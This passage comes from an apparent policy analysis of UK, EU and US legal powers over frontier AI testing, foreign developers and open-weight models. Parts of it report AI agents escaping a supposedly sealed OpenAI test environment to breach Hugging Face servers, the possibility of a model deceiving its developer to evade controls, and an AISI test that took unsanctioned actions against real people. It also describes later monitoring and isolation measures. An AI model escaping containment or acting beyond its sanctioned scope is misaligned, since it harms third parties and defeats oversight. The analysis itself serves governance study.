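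The Commission could counter that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and that under its 2025 guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run. This argument is strongest for a model already on the European market. Mondaq describes the attackers as a combination of OpenAI's models. If one of them was on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI already had a duty to manage its risks. OpenAI says only that Astra, then still unreleased, was not involved. For a model that OpenAI had never sold, the duty to reduce risks might begin only at launch.

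Timing is also an obstacle, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, after the breach. A company would object to any fine for what it did in July. The Commission can still ask questions, as it did in November, but a penalty would probably fail because the Commission would have to prove that OpenAI had broken a duty it already owed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety plans that cover catastrophic risks from using their own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The attorney general could therefore ask whether OpenAI was following its own plan when the agents escaped.

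The difficulty is the law's high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. One broader category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach might fit this category, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the size of the risk. New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July.

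Hacking laws are also hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer during a test. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes people who gain access to a computer knowing that they have no permission, and the main American statute requires intentional access. EU countries' laws follow a 2013 directive that also requires intent. An engineer who started a test in an environment she believed was sealed did not know or intend that it would reach someone else's server, and no court can convict an AI agent. Prosecutors would have a better case against managers who learned of an attack and let it continue.

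Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI had taken too little care. Even a large award of damages would come long after the test. To prevent the next breach, a regulator would need power over the testing itself.

If the agents had broken into a British hospital, AISI would have had no right to see OpenAI's records. Ministers' proposed clause on AI agents might eventually give inspectors that right. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence would cover development inside a company as well as release. Its definition, as quoted by Mondaq, covers a system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A developer would struggle to know in advance whether a new model had that ability, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might well not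 have met the definition.

OpenAI's own rules did most to change its internal testing. After the breach, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and encrypted stored versions of Astra. It also monitored all of Astra's tool use for misbehaviour and alerted staff who could stop the work. Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new controls. These measures are substantial, but they are voluntary and outsiders cannot easily check them. California could penalise OpenAI for dropping them only if they were part of its published plan.

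A law on internal use would need duties that begin when a developer runs a capable model rather than when it sells one. Nuclear operators, similarly, need a licence to run a reactor whether or not they sell the electricity. The hard part would be deciding which models the law should cover, because companies run thousands of harmless experiments and a regulator could not inspect them all.

Such a law would also have to cover the state's own testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its accident on 28 July involved 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It contained the accident within about an hour of discovering it. If Parliament gave AISI a right to demand dangerous models and run them with their safeguards off, someone other than AISI should check how safely it runs them.

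### A developer under another government's orders

A country can write a law that applies to companies abroad, but it can enforce the law only against people, property or business within its reach. Suppose Larkfield is an American company with no office, staff or bank account in Britain. Ofcom has fined 4chan, and a British regulator could likewise fine Larkfield for refusing to hand over a model, but American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. The regulator could much more easily enforce a fine against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

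When a developer is beyond a government's physical reach, the government usually relies on controlling access to its market. Parliament could forbid Larkfield to sell its model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and Larkfield would have to accept the test or lose its British customers. The EU and the United States can press harder because their markets are much larger. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce cited security grounds when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and it could try to exclude a Chinese AI service in a similar way.

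The threat is weaker if the country needs the product, as Britain needs foreign models. Smith points out that these models also help find the security flaws that attackers look for. If Larkfield withdrew its best model from Britain, hospitals and banks there would lose a means of defence, while attackers elsewhere would still have their tools.

The best evidence on how often companies hold models back is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the source of Smith's figures of 11% for the EU and 7% for Britain. GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each release with the American one, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

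The overall figures combine companies with very different records. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model, as ranked by one widely used index of capability. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited once, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus there through its website. European developers could still build applications on that model from the start.

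GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, and other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages, in nine. The 68 cases seem to include some models twice, because 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Co-author John Lidiard named the EU's data protection regulation as the main regulation involved, in comments published by Euronews (2026).

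This makes it probable that regulation caused most of the delays, but does not prove it. The researchers had to rely on public information, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a late product. Comparing Britain with the EU lends their view some support. The two have similar data protection laws, but European regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models, and the EU had more delays. The report has not been through formal peer review.

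The GovAI study gives much less support to the claim that AI safety laws drive models away. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties on these models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A duty to submit models for testing would also burden companies differently from data protection law. It might delay every important release by a few weeks, but companies would know the length of the delay from the start. The study cannot show how many companies would accept that delay in a market of Britain's size.

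The researchers found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that companies had delayed or withheld in Britain or the EU. They suggested that American national security concerns might now be the greater barrier to European access, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models.

Those controls show the limit of any British or European power over an American developer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that they covered foreigners even inside the United States. AISI's British staff therefore could not have avoided them by testing the models at the institute's San Francisco office.

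Suppose a British act gave Larkfield ten days to hand over a model and an American letter of this kind forbade it to do so. Larkfield would refuse AISI, because defying the American letter could send its executives to prison, while defying the British act would bring a fine that it might never pay. A British court might also think it unfair to punish a company for obeying its home country's criminal law.

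The regulator might not be able to read the order Larkfield was relying on, because Commerce sends such letters confidentially. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared in June, Commerce had not announced its reasons or legal basis for the letter to Anthropic.

A carefully drafted British law could reduce the conflict by requiring Larkfield to apply to Commerce for a licence to share the model with AISI, and penalising the company if it didn't apply. The law could also keep the model off the British market until the test took place. Britain could enforce that ban without American cooperation, but it would not have the model for as long as the US government refused the licence.

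The EU's position is not much better, because the Commission may have no right to see a model that the US government keeps out of Europe. In both places, the regulator cannot get what it demands if the developer's own government forbids it. Only an agreement between governments can fix that, and one may be hard to get. The US government has opposed its own states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and is unlikely to be more tolerant of foreign regulators.

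### A model that anyone can already download

Suppose Larkfield publishes its model's weights, and a month later testers find that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Larkfield can delete the files from its website, but by then thousands of people may have copies that run on their own computers. Larkfield cannot update those copies, and their owners can train away the model's refusals.

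Publishing a model's weights does make testing easier, since AISI can then run the model without anyone's permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. An institute with no powers can therefore learn a great deal about an open-weight model, but nobody can do much about the findings once the weights are public.

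The European Commission could order Larkfield to withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. But the order would not bind people who had already downloaded the model's files, so copies would remain even if Larkfield obeyed fully. The Commission might try to treat people who modify the model as its new providers, but under its guidelines they generally count as providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

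American export controls stop even earlier, because they generally do not cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public. A letter like Lutnick's would therefore have little to restrict once the weights were online. Commerce could try to exclude a Chinese open-weight model as it excluded Kaspersky, but the law behind that power exempts "informational materials", and a challenger would argue that published weights qualify. Californian officials could not have stopped the upload either.

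Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further for one kind of harm by making it a crime to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Police can therefore act against anyone in Britain who holds a copy. Parliament could ban possession because such a tool has no lawful use. It could hardly do the same for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use for ordinary work, even if that model could also help someone make a weapon.

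Websites that host models could remove a dangerous model's files, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. This would make the model harder for casual users to find, but a determined group could still use private copies. The Cabinet Office made a similar point when it rejected an emergency off switch. Mondaq reports that it said Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

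A power over open-weight models therefore has to apply before the weights are published. A regulator could require an independent test before a developer releases the weights of a highly capable model, and could forbid the release. Developers would object, with some reason, because open models let small companies and academics do work that they could not afford to buy from OpenAI. Limiting the rule to the few most capable models would answer much of that objection. But the rule would not bind a Chinese developer with no business in Britain, and British users could download that developer's models just as easily.

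Developers can also make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight biological models filtered this way. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training by someone determined to put the knowledge back might undo it. A regulator could require such filtering before release, and it is a better safeguard than a model's refusals, but it cannot guarantee that the model will stay safe.

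AISI's tests may be most useful here as a warning. In 2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, an open-weight model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection from two models, and Astra may have been an unusually large step.

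Ministers could do little in that time to stop such a model, but they could help its likely targets prepare. When AISI published its December tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would back such advice with legal duties on hospitals and water companies to protect their systems, whoever built the model that attacks them.
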